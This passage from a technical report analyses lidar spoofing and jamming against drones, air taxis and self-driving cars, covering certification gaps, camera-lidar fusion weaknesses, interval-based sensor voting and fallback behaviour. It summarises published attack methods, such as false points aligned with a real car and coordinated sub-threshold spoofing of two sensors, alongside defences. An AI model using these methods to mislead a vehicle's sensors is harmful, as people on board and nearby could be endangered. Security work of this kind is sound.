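Lidar jamming seems to fall outside the definition, because light is electromagnetic radiation and the attack works by flooding the receiver. Spoofing is harder to classify. A false echo is forged data, and it enters through the sensor, which could be called a system interface. But the standards grew out of concern about networks, wireless links and software loading, where an attacker has to get into the aircraft's electronics. A manufacturer could argue in good faith that a laser on the ground does not do that. This is an interpretation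 of the wording, not an official ruling. RTCA and EUROCAE have also worked on a revision, which may define the scope differently, so a developer would do well to settle the question with the certifying authority in writing.

If only spoofing counts as a security threat, the security assessment will not cover jamming, in which a laser blinds the sensor. The safety assessment may then treat the blinding as a random fault and assign it a low rate.

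### Drones and air taxis

Section 25.1309 does not apply to small drones. The FAA certified the Matternet M2 delivery drone in 2022 under criteria written for the purpose, which required the manufacturer to show by test that probable failures would not cause a loss of control or let the drone leave its permitted area. These included failures of propulsion, the command link and satellite navigation, but the list did not name lidar or rangefinders. A "probable failure" is one that happens without outside interference.

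In August 2025, the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) flying at or below 400 feet. Instead of obtaining a type certificate, manufacturers would declare that a design meets FAA-accepted industry standards. The proposal's cybersecurity duties mainly concern unauthorised access to networks and data, and it includes no specific test for spoofed optical sensors. A final rule could change any of these terms, but as proposed, protection against lidar interference would depend on whether industry committees write it into their standards.

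European rules for air taxis are much closer to those for airliners. EASA's special condition for small aircraft that take off and land vertically, first issued in 2019, also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over cities must meet the strictest level, a catastrophic failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A design that relied on one lidar to land would break the single-failure rule, because one undetected fault in that lidar could cause a crash.

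Two lidars of the same model might satisfy the calculation for random faults and still both be vulnerable to one laser. Whether the authority then asks for a different kind of sensor depends on how it treats deliberate interference, which in turn depends on the unsettled definition. The European operating rules for these aircraft, which took effect in May 2025, assume a pilot on board. Requirements for passenger flights without one were still being prepared then, so designers of pilotless air taxis could not yet tell how much credit, if any, they would get for a remote supervisor.

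## Camera and lidar combined when only the lidar is corrupted

One laser could blind two identical lidars at once, so a useful cross-check needs a different kind of sensor, usually a camera. A camera records the fine outlines and colours that a lidar's scattered points lack, but a single image doesn't measure distance directly. Self-driving cars already combine the two, and almost all the evidence on attacks that corrupt only the lidar comes from them. The removal experiments showed that an intact camera doesn't guarantee protection.

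### Where the software combines the sensors

Some systems combine raw camera and lidar data by calculating where each lidar point falls in the camera image and attaching the colour or other image features at that spot to the point. If jamming removes the points on a pedestrian, the software has nothing to attach the image data to, and the pedestrian drops out of the result. A false point in empty air picks up the colour of whatever lies behind it. As Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) note in *SARFusion*, this approach also depends on accurate alignment of the two sensors.

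Other systems combine learned features. One neural network turns the camera images into a grid of numbers describing the scene from above, another does the same with the lidar point cloud, and further layers use both grids to detect objects. These systems have no written rule for disagreement between the sensors. The corrupted lidar grid enters the same calculation as the intact camera grid, and the result depends on how much the network learned to rely on each. BEVFusion, a widely used detector of this type, can fail even when every lidar point is genuine. When Zhang and colleagues delayed its lidar data by one second, it missed a vehicle 10 m ahead.

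A system can also run a complete detector on each sensor and merge the two lists of objects. To decide whether a lidar object and a camera object are the same thing, the software projects the lidar's box into the image and measures the overlap:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area the two boxes share}}{\text{area they cover together}}$$

If an object on the camera's list and an object on the lidar's list overlap by more than a threshold, the software treats them as one object. A corrupted lidar affects only its own list, and a rule that engineers wrote and can inspect determines what happens to an object that appears on only one list.

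A cascade combines these designs. A camera detector first draws a box around a car in the image, and a second network then searches the lidar points lying in that direction. The second network never examines false points where the camera detector found nothing. But if the points on a real car are missing, the system knows the car's direction from the camera but can't measure its distance. This dependence on lidar for distance is probably the main reason the unaltered images did not help in the removal experiments.

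### Either detector or both

Merging separate detections is the easiest design to analyse. Suppose that the camera detector and the lidar detector each miss a real obstacle with probability m = 2 per cent and report one that is not there with probability f = 1 per cent, and that their errors are independent. The software can accept an obstacle if either detector reports it, or only if both do. The error rates are then

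$$\text{either:}\quad \text{miss} = m^2, \quad \text{invent} = 1-(1-f)^2$$

$$\text{both:}\quad \text{miss} = 1-(1-m)^2, \quad \text{invent} = f^2$$

| Situation | Either detector is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| No attack: misses a real obstacle | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| No attack: reports a false obstacle | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Lidar spoofed to show an obstacle: reports it | 100% | 1% |
| Lidar blinded to a real obstacle: misses it | 2% | 100% |

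If the aircraft accepts a detection from either sensor, it withstands lidar blinding about as well as it would with the camera detector alone, but a spoofer can trigger false detections at will. If it requires a detection from both sensors, it resists spoofing but fails completely against blinding. An attacker who knows which rule the aircraft uses will choose the attack that works against it.

The figures without an attack are optimistic because they assume the two sensors' errors are independent, which they rarely are. Both sensors perform poorly on thin wires and in fog. If the camera missed 20 per cent of the obstacles that the lidar missed, instead of 2 per cent, the "either" rule would miss 0.4 per cent of real obstacles, ten times the figure in the table.

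These rates are per look at the scene. At ten looks a second, the "either" rule would report a false obstacle about every five seconds, and the "both" rule about every 17 minutes. Requiring the same report in three consecutive looks would lengthen the "either" rule's interval to about three and a half hours, if errors in successive looks were independent. That makes the "either" rule usable with a small delay, but a spoofer who keeps the false obstacle in place for a third of a second can still trigger a false report.

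One detector's report and the other's silence carry surprisingly little information. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that an obstacle is present. A report multiplies them by 0.98/0.01 and a silence by 0.02/0.99, so

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.98}{0.01} \times \frac{0.02}{0.99} \approx 2 \times \text{old odds}$$

If the software put the chance of an obstacle at one in 1,000 per look, it should raise that to about one in 500 when the camera and lidar disagree. Reacting is still worthwhile if a collision would be more than about 500 times as bad as an unnecessary manoeuvre. The right response to a disagreement therefore depends on what the aircraft is doing.

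### Hovering, cruising and landing

For a hovering multirotor, an unnecessary reaction only uses battery power, so the "either" rule suits the decision to move off, though it has the drawback already noted for false walls.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop. In a turn banked at angle φ, its radius is

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\varphi}$$

where v is the speed and g is gravity. At 25 m/s and 30 degrees of bank, the radius is about 110 m, and the aircraft flies about 75 m forward, or three seconds, while moving 30 m sideways. The bank also raises its stalling speed by 7 per cent. A 60 degree bank would raise it by 41 per cent. A sharp turn away from a false obstacle at low height can therefore cause the accident it was meant to prevent, which favours the "both" rule for steep turns. But under that rule a blinded lidar hides every obstacle. A sensible compromise is to let either detector trigger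 a gentle climb, which costs little unless there is traffic above, and to require both for a steep turn.

To land, the software needs evidence that the ground is clear, rather than evidence of an obstacle. It should therefore require both sensors to find the site clear, which means rejecting the site if either reports an obstacle. If an obstacle is present and the lidar is blinded, the aircraft then has a 2 per cent chance of landing on it. Spoofing the lidar makes the aircraft reject the site, which is usually the safer error. The software should also require both sensors to agree that the aircraft is on the ground before it stops the motors.

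The camera can check a lidar reading only if it can measure the same thing. It may show a box on the landing site, but a single image is a poor guide to a slope of 5 degrees or a surface 1 m lower than it appears. The second detector in the table is therefore of almost no use against those errors.

### False points that agree with the camera

The table assumes that a spoofed obstacle gets no support from the camera. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tested attacks of that kind, which place false points without regard to the image. Three of the four fusion detectors generally accepted the false object less than 5 per cent of the time. The exception, EPNET, was already unreliable: nearly 40 per cent of its detections on unaltered recordings were false.

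The researchers then placed the false points in line with a real car. A box around a car in an image shows the car's direction but not its distance. The box corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region, or frustum, that starts at the camera and widens with distance. False points anywhere in this region project into the same box, so they pass the overlap test even if they are well behind or in front of the car. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the real object is and doesn't interfere with the camera.

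In one example, a car 25 m away returned 238 genuine points. After the researchers added 20 randomly scattered points about 7 m behind it, a cascade detector reported a car at the false position and none at the real one. A larger simulation tested seven detectors, four of which combined camera and lidar, on more than 75 million cases built from the KITTI recordings. Whichever detector was in use, the attacker could use almost every car 15 to 40 m away to create a false object. At 35 m, the attacker could also hide about half of the cars from every detector except EPNET.

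These results are less decisive than they sound. Hallyburton and colleagues counted a car as attackable if any combination of distance and number of points they tried worked. A real attacker would not know which combination that was. The physical demonstration used the VLP-16, with the lidar and the laser both stationary.

The attack was stronger when it continued over time. Tracking software follows objects from scan to scan with a gated filter like the one that estimates a drone's height. In a simulated two-second attack, the detector and the filter both accepted eight of ten sets of false points, and the filter produced a vehicle that appeared to be about one second from a collision. In another simulation, one second of gradually moving points made the car ahead seem to accelerate away. The team also altered recorded data, ran it through Apollo and replayed the resulting commands in a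 driving simulator, where the car made an emergency stop in its lane.

Defences that look for physically impossible objects did poorly. A check for lidar beams that pass through a supposed object missed nearly all the attacks on the fusion detectors. A check on the object's shadow missed 58 to 91 per cent of attacks and discarded most of the real objects.

A better check would measure distance with the camera. Software can estimate distance from the size of the box, as the person-following drones did, but a car should look only 10 per cent smaller at 67 m than at 60 m, which is within the normal variation between cars. A stereo pair like the one described for drones, with cameras 12 cm apart, would measure a shift of 3.4 pixels at 25 m and 2.6 pixels at 32 m, so telling those distances apart requires sub-pixel accuracy. Both methods work better close up, where an aircraft needs them most.

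An attack on an aircraft would also need a real object to line up with. An aircraft cruising over open fields passes few, but trees, masts and buildings surround many landing sites. The attack is more dangerous when it makes a real obstacle appear farther away. If a drone brakes at 3 m/s² to stop just short of a mast, and the software places the mast 7 m too far away, the drone hits it at about 6.5 m/s. This works only if the software replaces the real object with the false one, as the cascade did. An aircraft that treats every cluster of returns as an obstacle would keep the mast's real points on its map and brake for them.

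### Training a network to lose one sensor

Written rules can be changed after a bad test, but a network that combines learned features has to learn how to cope with a bad input. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, measured what happens when a sensor disappears altogether. Their scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding objects in the right places without inventing others. They used the nuScenes recordings:

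| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.669 | 0.564 | 0.011 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 0.674 | 0.645 | 0.200 |
| UniBEV | 0.642 | 0.582 | 0.350 |

Without lidar, the standard BEVFusion detected almost nothing, although its cameras worked perfectly. SB-BEVFusion has the same basic structure, but Essl and colleagues trained its later layers on a shuffled mixture of examples with both sensors, lidar alone and camera alone. This training raised the camera-only score about eighteenfold without lowering the score in normal conditions, but the detector still lost 70 per cent of its normal performance without lidar. UniBEV, which processes camera images differently, kept more than half of its score without lidar but did slightly worse in normal conditions.

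In this test the network skips the combining step because the lidar data are absent. A jammed or spoofed lidar still delivers points, so the system has to detect that they are bad. The same study also thinned out the lidar's beams, which is closer to jamming, and scored the results with the nuScenes detection score, which also counts errors in position, size and speed. UniBEV scored 0.398 at the worst level of thinning and 0.424 with no lidar at all, so it would have done slightly better by ignoring the damaged sensor. SB-BEVFusion did better with the thinned lidar (0.319) than without it (0.244), so the point at which to drop a sensor depends on the network.

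SARFusion makes that choice separately for each object. It has a camera branch, a lidar branch and a combined branch, and a small network called a router picks one based on the general conditions and the data around the object. During training, Zhao and colleagues degraded one input and taught the router to send objects to the other. They report better results than competing detectors in fog, snow, rain and strong sunlight. Those conditions make data look poor, but a false car made of dense, tidy points does not, so the router might well pick the lidar branch when it should not, though nobody appears to have tested this.

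Developers can't always retrain a detector already in service. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small add-on that corrects the combined features before the final detection step. It highlights gains of 1.2 per cent when cameras drop out and 4.4 per cent in low light, both camera failures in which the lidar still works.

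Deliberate attacks on systems that combine cameras with radar show a similar imbalance. Zhou (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five such systems and found that altering the camera data severely degraded their results, much more than altering the radar data did. The networks may rely mostly on the camera, just as BEVFusion relies on lidar. If so, adding radar, which lasers don't affect, would help an aircraft only to the extent that its network had learned to use it. Zhou recommends estimating each sensor's reliability separately, checking the sensors against each other and planning for the loss of one.

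### How much testing fusion has had

The low success rate of ordinary spoofing supports the view that fusion stops most attacks on a single sensor. Zhang and colleagues also call fusion a significant obstacle to such attacks, since a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the lidar data. But they found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines sensors, so it is unclear whether the other 55 would succeed against fusion.

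Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reached a similar result for road vehicles. Seven of the 48 studies they reviewed attacked fusion, and their table shows only one of these, by Hallyburton and colleagues, corrupting the lidar alone. The others alter camera images or satellite positions, sometimes together with lidar. Sixteen studies propose fusion-based defences, often without evidence that these would stop the attack in question. The review excludes drones, partly because their perception systems are often simpler and vary more.

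Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack on both sensors. They pasted a pedestrian into a camera image, added matching points to the lidar data and obtained a detection with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. They describe the detector, PointPillars, as a fusion model, but Hallyburton and colleagues class it as lidar-only, as do Khan and colleagues elsewhere in their own paper. If Khan and colleagues ran the usual version, the altered image did not affect the detection, and the result is not evidence about fusion.

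The evidence that a camera helps mostly concerns false objects placed without regard to the camera. For hidden objects, the more dangerous kind of error for an aircraft, experiments that removed lidar points suggest the opposite. A developer therefore shouldn't count a camera as protection against lidar jamming until the particular system has passed a test with the lidar points missing. The developer can do this without a laser by deleting points from recorded flights, leaving the images unchanged and running the aircraft's own software on the result.

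## Comparing independent height sources: voting, detection and fallback

A camera can show a box on a landing site, but it doesn't measure height accurately enough to reveal that a lidar has placed the ground a metre too low. A radar altimeter is a better check on height, as is a barometer or satellite receiver combined with a terrain map. The accuracy of these sources ranges from about a metre to ten metres or more, so a plain average would be less accurate than the best source alone. The software needs a method that accounts for the precision of each source and still works when one of them is wrong.

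### Fusing intervals instead of single readings

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, proposed such a method for programs that control industrial processes. The software turns each reading into an interval wide enough to contain the true value if the sensor is working. A rangefinder that is accurate to 1 m and reads 30 m gives the interval 29–31 m. The designer also chooses f, the number of the n sensors that may be wrong at the same time. If c(x) is the number of intervals that contain the point x, the fused result runs from l to h, where

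$$l = \min\{x : c(x) \ge n-f\}, \qquad h = \max\{x : c(x) \ge n-f\}$$

Marzullo's fusion interval runs from the lowest to the highest point that lies in at least n − f of the n sensor intervals. It always contains the true value if no more than f sensors are wrong, because at least n − f intervals then contain that value. Rushby (2002) confirmed this with a computer-checked proof in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*.

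The width of the result depends on how f compares with n:

- If f is below n/3, the result is no wider than the interval of some correct sensor.
- If f is at least n/3 but below n/2, the result is no wider than the interval of some sensor, which may be a faulty one.
- If f is n/2 or more, the result can be arbitrarily wide.

Ivanov, Pajic and Lee add in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* (2014) that the result may miss the true value in the last case. Rushby proved that this happens only if more than f sensors are wrong.

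Tolerating one faulty sensor under the strictest bound therefore takes four sensors. Suppose two correct sensors give 24–31 m and 29–36 m, while a faulty third gives 0–100 m. With f = 1 the result is 24–36 m, wider than either correct interval. A fourth, correct sensor at 28–33 m narrows the result to 28–33 m. This problem mainly affects sensors that report their own uncertainty. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the software sets each interval's width from the manufacturer's specification, so a false reading can shift an interval but not widen it.

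All the intervals have to describe the same moment, so Marzullo widens older ones by the most the quantity could have changed since the reading. If a drone can climb or sink at 5 m/s, a satellite height that is 0.2 seconds old needs another metre at each end.

### Four sources at 30 m

Suppose that a drone hovers 30 m above the ground with four sources of height, and the designer has set f = 1. The radar altimeter gives 28.5–31.5 m. The barometric altitude minus the map's ground elevation gives 24–34 m, and the satellite altitude minus the same elevation gives 27–35 m. The lidar is accurate to 1 m. A point counts if it lies in at least three of the four intervals:

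| Lidar reading | Lidar interval | Fused result | Midpoint | Lidar flagged as faulty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 29–31 m | 28.5–31.5 m | 30 m | No |
| Crude spoof | 41–43 m | 28.5–31.5 m | 30 m | Yes |
| Subtle spoof | 31–33 m | 28.5–33 m | 30.75 m | No |
| Largest upward effect | 32–34 m | 28.5–34 m | 31.25 m | No |
| Largest downward effect | 27–29 m | 27–31.5 m | 29.25 m | No |

The other three sources outvote the crude spoof. Marzullo's method also flags any sensor whose interval does not intersect the result, so it flags the lidar as faulty. With the subtle spoof, the lidar interval overlaps the barometer and satellite intervals. Points up to 33 m now lie in three intervals, which widens the result and shifts its midpoint by 0.75 m. The software does not flag the lidar because its interval intersects the result.

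The barometer's interval ends at 34 m, so no point above 34 m can lie in three intervals, and the midpoint can rise by at most 1.25 m. If the controller holds the midpoint at 30 m, the drone sinks by up to 1.25 m and stays there, as long as the other sources' errors don't change. With a single rangefinder, a slow drift passed the innovation gate and took the drone to the ground. Interval fusion compares the sensors' readings at one moment, so earlier false readings do not affect the comparison.

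Ivanov and colleagues proved that an attacker gains most by corrupting the most precise sensors. Corrupting the least precise ones does not increase the worst-case width of the combined interval, because their intervals are wide even when correct. In the example, a spoofed barometer cannot push the result beyond 28.5–31.5 m, a width of 3 m, while a spoofed lidar can widen it to 5.5 m. Lidar is often the most precise height sensor on a small aircraft, which makes it the most useful one to attack.

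When a false reading rises slowly, the result changes abruptly when the software rejects it. As the bottom of the lidar interval passes 34 m, the result shrinks from 28.5–34 m to 28.5–31.5 m in one step and its midpoint drops by 1.25 m. Rushby warns that such a jump can pass through the control software as a "thump". He describes an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier that avoids the jump. It takes the (f + 1)th largest lower end and the (f + 1)th smallest upper end, so small changes in the readings produce only small changes in the result. However, even an absurd reading can keep the result wide. In the example, this method gives 28.5–33 m for the subtle spoof and 28.5–34 m for the crude one.

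Discarding a flagged lidar also uses up the allowance for faults. With three sources left and f reduced to 0, the result is still 28.5–31.5 m, but one more false source could corrupt it. Keeping f = 1 allows for another fault, but a point then needs to lie in only two of the three intervals, and the result widens to 27–34 m.

The order in which sensors send their readings can matter too. On many vehicles, all components share one data line, so a compromised component that sends last can first read what the others have sent. Ivanov and colleagues recommend that the most precise sensors send first. With three sensors of widths 5, 11 and 17, one of them compromised, this order gave a result with an average width of 10.8, compared with 13.6 for the reverse order. The order helps against an attacker inside the electronics but not against a laser on the ground, which can't read the data line.

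### Which end of the interval to use

A fused interval is a range of possible heights, so every rule in the flight software that uses height needs rewriting. Marzullo gives the example of a reaction vessel with a relief valve that must open above a certain pressure. To prevent an explosion, the valve should open when any point in the interval exceeds the limit, even though it will sometimes open unnecessarily. A program that injects a catalyst only above a minimum pressure should instead wait until every point in the interval exceeds that minimum.

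A rule for keeping clear of the ground should use the lower end of the height range. All the spoofs that made the lidar read too high left the lower end at 28.5 m, so they could not make the drone descend under this rule. A spoof that made the lidar read too low could reduce the lower end to 27 m and make the drone climb 1.5 m, which is safer than descending unless something is overhead.

A rule that stops the motors or cuts the power should use the upper end of the height interval. Under such a rule, the two radar altimeters on flight 1951 would have been enough to keep the engines powered. With n = 2 and f = 1, the interval runs from −8 feet to about 2,000 feet. It is too wide to fly by, but it contains the true height, and its upper end is far above the 27 feet at which the autothrottle began to cut the engines to idle.

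If the radar altimeter is accurate to 1.5 m, the upper end may still be 1.5 m when the aircraft is on the ground, and the motors would never stop. Confirming a landing therefore requires a sensor that detects contact. Amazon's MK27, the model before the MK30, had a lidar and two squat switches, and its software accepted a landing if two of the three agreed, according to an unnamed person quoted by Claims Journal. Under that rule, a false lidar reading of the ground at 217 feet would have counted as one vote out of three. According to a Slashdot summary, an Amazon spokesperson said the company had found ways to replicate the sensors it removed from the MK30, but the summary does not explain how.

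### Sources that fail together

The worked example uses four sources, but two of them subtract the same map elevation. Suppose the map places the ground 8 m too low, which is within the typical error of about 10 m in standard terrain data. The barometer then gives 32–42 m and the satellite receiver 35–43 m. If the lidar reading is genuine, no height falls within three of the four intervals, because two sources agree on about 30 m and the other two on about 40 m. The software can detect that more than one source is wrong but cannot identify which ones.

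If the map is wrong and the crude spoof is also present, the barometer, satellite and lidar intervals overlap at 41–42 m, which becomes the result. Its lower end is 11 m too high, and it is only 1 m wide, so it looks more precise than before. The software also flags the radar altimeter, the only correct source, as faulty. The guarantee no longer applies because three sources are wrong and the designer allowed for one.

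Widening the two map-based intervals by 10 m at each end would allow for the map error. They become 14–44 m and 17–45 m, and the crude spoof at 41–43 m fits inside both. The resulting interval, 28.5–43 m, contains the true height, but the software no longer detects the spoof.

A better approach is to count the two map-based heights as one source, using the range where they overlap. The aircraft then has three sources: radar, lidar and map. If only the map is wrong, the radar and the genuine lidar agree on 29–31 m, and the software flags the map. If only the lidar is wrong, the radar and the map outvote it. If the map and lidar are both wrong in the same direction, the result is still wrong, and guarding against that requires another source that uses neither the map nor the laser. Satellite spoofing is also in this group of failures, because a false position corrupts both map-based heights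 at once.

Extra lidars of the same model add little protection. Suppose a drone carries two identical lidars and a radar altimeter, and its software is set to tolerate one faulty sensor (f = 1). If one laser makes both lidars falsely read 41–43 m, the software accepts that height and flags the radar as faulty. Marzullo's method assumes that sensors fail independently, but identical units exposed to the same light do not. Malware could also make identical lidars fail together. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) showed that malicious code inside a lidar can falsify its output before any other software receives it.

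Ordinary software faults spread in the same way. *GURU* (2026), a study of automation for critical systems, reports that the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Pendleton was an example involving two aircraft. Both drones carried the same software update, so neither could have served as a check on the other.

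To compare pairs of sensors, a designer can ask what single event would corrupt both, and whether the two measure the same thing:

| Pair | What could corrupt both | What else separates their readings |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical lidars | One laser, fog, dust, a mirror, a firmware fault | Almost nothing |
| Lidar and downward camera | Fog, dust, a shared processor | The camera needs light and visible texture |
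| Lidar and radar altimeter | Shared software, power supply or mounting | Over trees, the lidar may measure the canopy and the radar a lower surface |
| Lidar and satellite height with map | Shared software, or two coordinated attacks | The map omits trees and new buildings |
| Barometer with map and satellite height with map | The map, or a false satellite position | Almost nothing once the map is wrong |

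By this test the lidar and the radar altimeter make the best pair for height, since light aimed at the lidar does not affect the radar altimeter and neither needs the map. Over woodland, though, they can differ by many metres without any fault or attack. Setting the intervals wide enough to avoid false alarms there lets an attacker introduce larger errors without being detected.

Other fusion methods also assume that an attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) measures how far the readings in each possible group of N − q sensors spread around their average, where N is the number of sensors and q the number under attack. Its guarantee requires N − 2q to be at least 1, which is the same condition. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment beyond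 that limit, in which researchers controlled an estimate of tilt by interfering with all three contributing sensors in a particular sequence.

### Two sensors attacked below the alarm threshold

An attacker who corrupts two sensors consistently can keep them in agreement. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, simulated such an attack on a drone with lidar, satellite navigation, inertial sensors and a barometer. The drone flew a wide spiral at heights of about 40 to 60 m while a Kalman filter combined the sensor readings. An alarm compared each sensor's innovations (measured minus predicted values) with a threshold.

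The simulated attacker knew how the drone moves, how its controller works and what the alarm threshold was. From 60 to 160 seconds into the flight, the attacker falsified the lidar and satellite readings together, always by less than the threshold. At both attack strengths tested, the drone visibly left its course and the alarm did not go off.

Tian and colleagues exposed the attack by making the drone perform small extra movements that the attacker could not predict. Suppose a drone holding 30 m accelerates upward at 1 m/s² for two seconds, rising 2 m. The barometer and inertial sensors register the climb, and a genuine lidar would too. An attacker who calculates false readings from the expected flight path will still report about 30 m. If the trusted sensors place the drone at 32 m, give or take 0.6 m, and the lidar's own error is at most 0.9 m, a genuine lidar reading must lie between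 30.5 and 33.5 m, so a reading of 30 m reveals the attack.

The actual method does this in three dimensions. It calculates the set of readings consistent with the trusted sensors and chooses movements that push this set away from the readings expected from an attacker. The attacker may control the lidar, the satellite receiver or both, so the software lists these possibilities and rules them out when readings fall outside the set.

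| Attack strength | Satellite attack exposed after | Lidar attack exposed after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 s | 4.6 s |
| 0.9 | 0.7 s | 1.4 s |

The weaker attack took longer to expose, so a patient attacker can gain time. Tian and colleagues capped the extra acceleration used in the checks at 2 m/s², about a fifth of gravity. They had calculated that no acceleration below 1.47 m/s² could guarantee exposure in advance and that 2.94 m/s² would be enough. If the drone accelerated in one direction at the cap and the controller did not correct it, it would move about 2 m in 1.4 seconds and 21 m in 4.6 seconds. That is acceptable in open air but dangerous beside a building or just above a pad, so a drone should make these checks before it starts its final descent.

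The simulation also makes assumptions that favour the defender. The barometer and inertial sensors give true readings, and the software is told to trust them. Probing starts at 60 seconds, exactly when the attack does, supposedly because the detector's output looked suspicious, although the attack was designed to raise no alarm. A real aircraft would have to probe at intervals without any prompt. The alarm threshold was also low. At the significance level Tian and colleagues chose, about one genuine reading in 20 exceeds it, which at ten readings a second would mean a false alarm from each sensor every two seconds. A practical threshold would be higher and leave the attacker more room.

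Probing probably would not expose an attack that adds a constant offset to each genuine reading, because the reading still changes correctly when the drone moves. Only a trusted measurement of absolute height would reveal the offset. In the simulation, that measurement comes from the barometer, whose altitude must be combined with the map to give height above ground.

### Predicting what the sensors should report

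A drone's own commands give another check. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always holds because its motion follows physical laws. If the software knows how hard the motors are pushing, it can calculate how the drone should move and compare this with the sensors. For a quadcopter, the vertical part of the model is

$$\dot v_z = \frac{U_t}{m}\cos\phi\cos\theta - g$$

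where v_z is the vertical speed, U_t the total thrust, m the mass, φ and θ the roll and pitch angles, and g gravity.

Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, used this kind of model on an Intel drone running PX4. Their software adds up small disagreements over time instead of judging each one separately. If r is the latest difference between the prediction and the reading, it updates a running total S:

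$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - b)$$

The allowance b is a little larger than the usual noise, so the total stays near zero in normal flight. Suppose b is 0.15 m and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 1 m. A steady disagreement of 0.35 m, as large as the jumps of false shapes on the VLP-16, adds 0.2 m per reading and sets off the alarm at the sixth reading, which takes 0.6 seconds at ten readings a second. A 1.1 m gate on single readings would never reject a disagreement that small. A steady disagreement of 0.14 m never sets off the alarm, so the method limits a careful attacker but does not stop one.

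Quinonez and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that used a simpler linear model and checked for errors within fixed time windows. Their method detected attacks faster and with fewer false alarms, and an attacker who stayed below the alarm threshold diverted the drone less. The method used about 5.4 per cent of the drone's processor. The drone tests covered only satellite navigation and the gyroscope, so they do not show how well the method would detect a false lidar height.

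Such a model predicts how the aircraft moves but contains no information about the terrain, so it can check a range reading only over ground that is flat or accurately mapped. It also needs the correct mass. If a delivery drone released a parcel that made up a tenth of its total mass, it would accelerate upwards at about 1.1 m/s² under unchanged thrust, and software still using the old mass would detect a disagreement between the sensors and the model.

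Another aircraft's lidar can also provide a check. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated two cars that exchanged scans. A false object in one car's scan was missing from the other's, so the software removed it. The software also treats the area behind any cluster of points as occupied, because the lidar can't detect anything there, and marks as unsafe any area that is occupied in both cars' scans. If false points hide a real pedestrian from the first car, the pedestrian's position is still marked unsafe, because it lies behind those points in the first car's scan and the second car detects the pedestrian.

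This comparison depends on the false points appearing in the scan. In the removal attack by Cao and colleagues, the software discarded those points for being too close, so the comparison would need the data from before that filter. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker reaches only one lidar and that both cars know their own positions. A delivery drone usually flies alone, but a lidar fixed beside a landing pad could replace the second vehicle. The data link between them would also need protection.

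### What the aircraft does without its lidar

Once the software has decided that the lidar is false, the safest response depends on the phase of flight. The following is an inference from the earlier cases, for a multirotor drone that also carries a radar altimeter, a barometer and satellite navigation:

| Phase | Response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise at 120 m | Continue, or turn back, at an altitude above all mapped ground | The map or the satellite position is also wrong |
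| Low flight among obstacles | Stop, then climb through space that the drone has just flown through or observed | Wires overhead, or no room to climb indoors |
| Hover above a delivery point | Climb and move away, then retry a limited number of times | The battery runs low |
| Descent, high enough to abort | Stop the descent and climb | The attacker repeats the interference at every attempt |
| Last few metres | Finish the landing slowly by radar altimeter and contact switch | An obstacle that only the lidar would have detected |

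Continuing is often reasonable in cruise, where the drone does not need the lidar. Climbing may not be allowed, because a drone at 120 m is already at the 400-foot limit that applies to many flights. A drone that loses its lidar at 30 m benefits more from climbing. ArduPilot's developers consider the stored terrain map adequate from 60 m upwards, and a drone climbing from 30 m at 3 m/s reaches that height in ten seconds.

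The stopping formula used for the helicopters also gives the height below which the drone should no longer abort. Suppose a drone descends at 3 m/s, takes half a second to react and slows at 2 m/s². It descends 1.5 m before it reacts and another 2.25 m while stopping, or 3.75 m in all. If its radar altimeter is accurate to 1.5 m, 5.25 m is the lowest indicated height at which an abort is certain to stop it above the ground. Below that, it should slow down and land.

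A drone can land gently without a precise height by descending at 0.5 m/s until a switch registers contact. It then hits the ground as hard as if it had dropped from about 1.3 cm, whatever its height estimate was. Descending from an indicated 5 m, which may really be 6.5 m, takes up to 13 seconds, during which the drone must hold its horizontal position. If satellite navigation has also failed, it has to do so with inertial sensors and a camera, with the drift described for lidar-map navigation.

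Battery level should limit how long a drone hovers. The software can calculate the charge needed to fly to an alternative site and land there, add a margin, and send the drone to that site when the battery falls to that level. An attacker can then waste the drone's spare energy but not the energy it needs to land safely. A fixed-wing aircraft has to circle instead, which takes more space and may bring it back into the laser's line of sight on every lap.

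*Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to gain time for these responses. The software replaces a corrupted sensor's readings with values from a model of the vehicle. The researchers tested it on six vehicles, including a real quadrotor, and report that it prevented crashes during attacks on several sensors. Such substitute readings can keep a drone steady while it climbs away, but they can't supply the height of ground that is missing from the model.

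### A simple monitor over a complex autopilot

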